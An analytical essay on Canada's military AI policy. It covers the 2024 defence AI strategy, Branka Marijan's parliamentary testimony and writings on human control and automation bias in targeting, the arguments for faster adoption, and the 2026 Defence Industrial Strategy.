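Project Ploughshares does not oppose all military use of AI. It mainly criticizes the Department of National Defence for adopting broad principles without specifying which systems Canadian forces may use and for what purposes. Branka Marijan made that case to a parliamentary committee in November 2024. She has since warned that when software recommends targets, a person can formally approve an attack without really deciding on it.

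### The department's AI strategy

The Department of National Defence (2024) repeated the 2017 defence policy's undefined phrase, "appropriate human involvement", in its first AI strategy, which covers both the department and the Canadian Armed Forces. It aims to make them "AI-enabled" by 2030 and divides the work into five "lines of effort":

- fielding and using AI, with a new internal AI centre to test systems and advise on them
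- managing change in an organization that, by its own account, has tended to reward conformity
- ethics, safety and trust
- talent and training
- partnerships with allies, industry and universities

The department acknowledged that each command was pursuing AI separately and that no roadmap existed. It gave two modest projects as examples. One predicted when machinery on navy ships would need repair, up to a week ahead and 75 percent of the time. The other was a prototype chatbot that answered questions about military dress. But the department also expects AI to make targeting more accurate.

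Five of the strategy's six guiding principles mostly concern management, such as securing good data and using AI only where it is likely to beat existing methods. The sixth is about human control. In the Department of National Defence's *Guiding Principles*, AI is to "augment, not replace" human decisions. People may have a minimal role in low-risk uses, but applications involving lethal force "must always retain the human in the loop". Kened Sadiku, a department spokesperson, told Reevely that a human can challenge biased data and be held accountable for the decision.

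This is firmer than the 2017 wording. Read literally, it would stop Canada from using a fully autonomous weapon, and perhaps even from letting a ship's defences fire automatically at incoming missiles. However, the department did not define "in the loop", so the phrase could cover both an officer who studies a target for an hour and one who glances at a screen and presses a button.

The principle also covers only Canada's own conduct. The main text of the strategy mentions neither the 2019 commitment nor autonomous weapons. Its examples of "robotics and autonomous systems" are remotely piloted surveillance, bomb-disposal robots and cyber defence.

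The department moved towards the military AI standards that Marijan had requested in 2020 by promising ethics principles, a risk framework and practical tools for project teams. But it also acknowledged that some defence uses may fall outside the government's general AI policy, and told senior officials to develop guidance together where no rules existed. By the department's own account, the gap she had identified therefore remained in 2024.

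### Marijan's testimony to Parliament

On 7 November 2024 Marijan appeared by video before the House of Commons Standing Committee on National Defence, which was studying that year's update to defence policy. According to the committee's *Evidence* (2024), she made three recommendations: closer work between departments and more diplomatic capacity, a broader view of security in relation to climate change, and more guidance on the use of new technologies in defence.

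She said the policy update mentioned AI and machine learning with "little substantive detail". She wanted a full framework for AI in defence that set out Canada's commitments to human control and legal accountability. She also asked for a clearer position on working with allies that might deploy autonomous weapons. Canadian forces often fight in coalitions, so under a rule that binds only Canadian systems, they could still rely on an ally's autonomous weapons.

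Most of her comments on the AI strategy came in answers to MPs. She said the department had consulted her on it but that the strategy needed "more substance". She asked whether the military would use AI for targeting or for office work such as recruiting, and said the military had no clear policies on which systems were permissible. She later called the strategy "more of a guidance or vision document".

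That description is mostly fair. The department wrote that the strategy provided "a vision and direction", and left responsibilities and deadlines to a later implementation plan. The strategy's main text does not list permitted or prohibited systems. Marijan overstated the point slightly, because the rule on lethal force is a limit, and the department said that existing law, rules of engagement and targeting procedures would also apply to AI. It is unconfirmed whether the department has since published the promised ethics principles or risk framework.

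Marijan's views were closer to the department's on bias. When the Conservative MP James Bezan asked about racial and gender bias in algorithms, she answered that technical fixes would not be enough and that it must be clear who makes decisions and who is accountable for them. The department had already accepted in the strategy that biased data can cause harm and that people must be able to trace and explain decisions made with AI.

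Marijan's assessment of Canada's progress is more open to question. She told MPs that Canada was one of the first countries with a military AI strategy and had not fallen behind similar states. Yet the Canadian strategy records that the United States, Australia and Britain opened defence AI centres between 2018 and 2022, and that the American one was meant to help carry out a strategy. DAIO's *When the Teeth Eat the Tail*, a 2023 study from a European research project on defence AI, called the Canadian military "badly positioned" for digital change despite the country's strength in AI research. Her claim is better supported for research than for the armed forces' ability to use it. She thought Canada lagged mainly on regulation and cited the Netherlands and South Korea as models.

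Bezan also asked whether Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had any ethical concerns about such technology. Marijan acknowledged that these states posed a real problem, but said that copying whatever they accept would lead to "a race to the bottom" and that Canada should negotiate with them. Her reply did not fully answer the military worry behind the question, that an opponent may gain an advantage while talks continue.

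She said Canada had "sat on the sidelines" of the international discussions on autonomous weapons. She blamed a lack of political vision and a shortage of resources at the foreign and defence departments, and said the country had plenty of legal and technical expertise.

This is her only confirmed testimony to Parliament on military AI. It is unconfirmed whether the committee took up her recommendations in a report or whether the government responded to them. Other MPs have paid the subject little attention. Giuliani (2026), a student volunteer writing for Mines Action Canada, followed the Commons industry committee's study of AI, whose last meeting was in June 2026. Autonomous weapons came up once, when Yoshua Bengio called for regulation and international cooperation in his testimony.

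### A person who approves without deciding

A decision-support system recommends targets or actions to a person who formally decides. The department's rule allows such a system even for lethal force, because a human remains in the loop. Marijan's "The Autonomous Conductor?", in the spring 2026 issue of Project Ploughshares' journal, explains why having a human in the loop may not be enough.

She compares a commander to an orchestra conductor, who sets the tempo and relies on the musicians to play the notes. She fears that the conductor will stay on the podium while software sets the tempo and picks the score. Her main example is Svod, a Russian system that appears designed to combine data from drones, other sensors and battlefield reports into a single picture for commanders and front-line units. Analysts think Russia introduced it partly because its officers made decisions too slowly in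 individual engagements. She adds that the United States and several other countries have more sophisticated systems.

Such software can influence a decision by selecting which information an officer sees, ranking the possible targets and presenting a few options, which makes others harder to consider. The officer is then prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, especially under time pressure. In an interview with Puddister (2025), *Project Ploughshares researcher calls for ‘meaningful human control’ over AI-enabled warfare*, Marijan compares this to drivers who follow a GPS down a bad road because they trust its directions over their own judgment. She also cites the researchers Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey on a bias towards acting even when doing nothing would turn out better.

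If several linked units and a piece of software all shape an attack, it may be hard to identify who decided on it and who is responsible. An enemy could also feed false data into the network and mislead everyone who relies on it.

Marijan's strongest evidence comes from Gaza. She told Puddister that Israeli forces' targets had increased from 50–100 a year to 50–100 a day with the help of such systems, and that people spent about 20 seconds reviewing each recommendation. At that speed a reviewer can do little more than confirm what the software proposes. But she acknowledged that these details came from journalists, because Israel had not disclosed how it used the systems. The case also cannot isolate the software's effect, because commanders' policy helps determine how many people an army attacks and how much harm to civilians it tolerates. None of her examples involves Canadian forces.

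The Canadian strategy contains safeguards against automation bias, although the department does not use the term. It warns against "inappropriate reliance on automated decision systems", requires staff to check AI outputs against expert judgement, and includes plans to train leaders in keeping people appropriately involved. It does not specify how much time or information a person needs before approving an attack, so a rushed approval could satisfy the rule on lethal force.

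Leah West holds that people remain responsible for the systems they use, and she told Reevely that not understanding a system is no excuse. Her view settles who should answer for a bad attack, while Marijan is asking whether the officer who approved the attack had a real chance to prevent it. The two views are compatible, because an officer could be fully responsible in law and still have been badly placed to decide.

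Marijan would accept any term that most states could agree on, provided it guaranteed significant human control. But she told Puddister that American phrases such as "appropriate levels of human involvement" seemed to allow for cases with little or no human involvement. The same criticism applies to the phrase in Canada's 2017 policy, although the 2024 rule on lethal force partly addresses it.

### The case for military AI

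The Department of National Defence's *DM/CDS Message* (2024), which launched the strategy, said AI would help to rebuild the armed forces, develop new capabilities and keep Canada able to operate with its allies. In their foreword, General Wayne Eyre, then chief of the defence staff, and Bill Matthews, the deputy minister, wrote that allies were adopting AI quickly and that Canada had to sense, decide and act at the same pace or lose its "credibility and relevance as a fighting force".

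The department also argued that modern sensors already produce more data than its analysts can process, so without software some of it goes unread and commanders make decisions with worse information. It added that AI can spare personnel repetitive or dangerous tasks.

Outside experts have also argued for speed. Philippe Lagassé of Carleton University, who testified to the defence committee on the same day as Marijan, said Canada could not work fully with its allies unless it digitized its forces faster. Andrew Leslie, a retired general, told MPs that Canadian troops in Latvia lacked a full range of drones and the dispersed command systems that soldiers need to survive on a modern battlefield. The defence analyst Salt (2025), in *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Defence*, regards the adoption of AI as settled and asks only how deeply armed forces will integrate it.

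West added a humanitarian argument. People she knows in the Canadian forces want AI to make war more efficient, which in her view means fewer innocent deaths. She also said that current systems are not ready to engage targets in areas full of civilians. Daniel Araya, of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, thinks AI is too fast for humans to keep mediating combat and that automated warfare is inevitable. He considers this dangerous and wants Canada to mediate talks on international limits, a policy position close to Marijan's.

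Cohere, Canada's leading AI developer, has been seeking defence contracts. When Reevely asked whether the company would insist on terms that kept its tools out of autonomous weapons, a spokesperson did not answer directly. He said Cohere worked with allied governments under established legal and oversight systems and expected them to use its technology accordingly.

Marijan does not dispute much of this. She told MPs that Canada should use AI for defence and address the ethical and legal problems, and she told Puddister that many military uses raised no humanitarian concern. But she disagrees with the claim that everything must move faster. In her spring article she asks whether the change in tempo is always necessary or sometimes comes from what the researcher Zena Assaad calls a "fabricated fear of falling behind".

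Her question is a good one, because data overload is a reason to use software that sorts information, but it does not mean commanders must choose targets more quickly. The strategy does not distinguish between a ship's crew, who have seconds to respond to a missile, and officers planning to strike a building, who often have longer. CIGI's *Militarizing AI*, a commentary broadly sympathetic to adaptation, also calls the strategy "an important starting point" that needs more open debate.

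### The January 2026 consultation

Global Affairs Canada held its annual consultation with civil society on arms control in January 2026, days after Prime Minister Mark Carney's speech in Davos about the breakdown of the rules-based order. Marijan wrote in the spring issue of the Ploughshares journal that officials and campaigners shared many concerns. She concluded that if Canada wanted real influence, it would have to "invest more seriously in diplomacy" and build specialized capacity on emerging technologies, including expertise outside government. She was unsure whether the government would recognize how much was needed.

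This was essentially her first recommendation to MPs in 2024. It is plausible, but she has not specified how many diplomats or technical specialists Canada needs, so it would be hard to tell when the government had done enough. Marijan made a related criticism of the government's national AI strategy, which is separate from the military one. In *Canada’s AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy*, she argued that Canada needed more than an economic plan if it wanted to help write the rules.

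Ploughshares has a financial interest in the call for outside expertise, and some of its money already comes from the department it criticizes. According to a note in the summer 2026 issue of Project Ploughshares' journal, DND's Mobilizing Insights in Defence and Security program funded the research behind Marijan's article on middle powers. In it, she suggests that like-minded states align their standards for buying military AI and coordinate how they assign accountability over a weapon's whole life. The funding has evidently not stopped her from criticizing the government, since the same issue contains her criticism of its new industrial strategy.

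### The Defence Industrial Strategy

The Government of Canada released *Canada's Defence Industrial Strategy* on 17 February 2026. Ministers pledged $6.6 billion to strengthen the domestic arms industry, out of $81.8 billion in new defence investment. Within ten years, they want Canadian firms to win 70 percent of defence acquisitions and the country's defence exports to grow by half. They described AI and quantum computing as "game-changing on the battlefield" and as sources of economic growth, which made military AI part of the government's plan for jobs as well as for defence.

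Uncrewed and autonomous systems for land, air and sea are one of the strategy's ten priority areas, according to a summary by the law firm BLG (2026). In July, the Government of Canada (2026) followed with a Defence Drone Initiative to build domestic capacity. Doug Guzman, head of the government's new Defence Investment Agency, said the initiative would improve military readiness and create jobs. The amount the government has set aside for uncrewed systems is unconfirmed.

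An uncrewed vehicle does not have to carry a weapon or choose its own targets, so this spending does not contradict the rule on lethal force. But Marijan had told Puddister that much current research is about adding AI to existing platforms such as drones. Canada could later add other functions to a drone it bought for surveillance, and the department would then need the detailed rules she had asked for in 2024.

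Marijan and Jessica Stewart, a fellow at the Canadian Maritime Security Network, responded in the summer issue, focusing on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. They called the government's bet on it "not irrational", but said Canada risked treating innovation as a defence strategy before deciding what its forces must be able to do. They wanted the government to choose among priorities such as Arctic surveillance, intelligence-sharing within NATO and high-intensity combat. They also wanted stronger export controls and clear accountability when systems fail.

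The ten priority areas are broad, which supports their complaint about focus. They were also concerned that foreign companies would acquire inventions funded by Canadian taxpayers. The government had anticipated this concern and made domestic control of critical intellectual property one of the strategy's aims.

Ploughshares was more worried that armed forces' growing dependence on commercial data centres and satellites may make this infrastructure a target. It cited reported drone attacks on three Amazon data centres in the Gulf region on 1 March 2026. Civilians rely on the same infrastructure, so such attacks could harm them even when no autonomous weapon is involved.

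Their colleague Kelsey Gallagher criticized the export target. He wrote that the government planned to sell far more weapons without strengthening its checks on where they end up, and that it mentioned export controls only when discussing faster permits. Most sales to the United States are exempt from case-by-case human rights assessments, and American authorities can pass the goods on to other countries.

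Neither article discusses the industrial strategy's plan to build uncrewed and autonomous systems, although that is the part of the strategy most closely related to the 2019 commitment.
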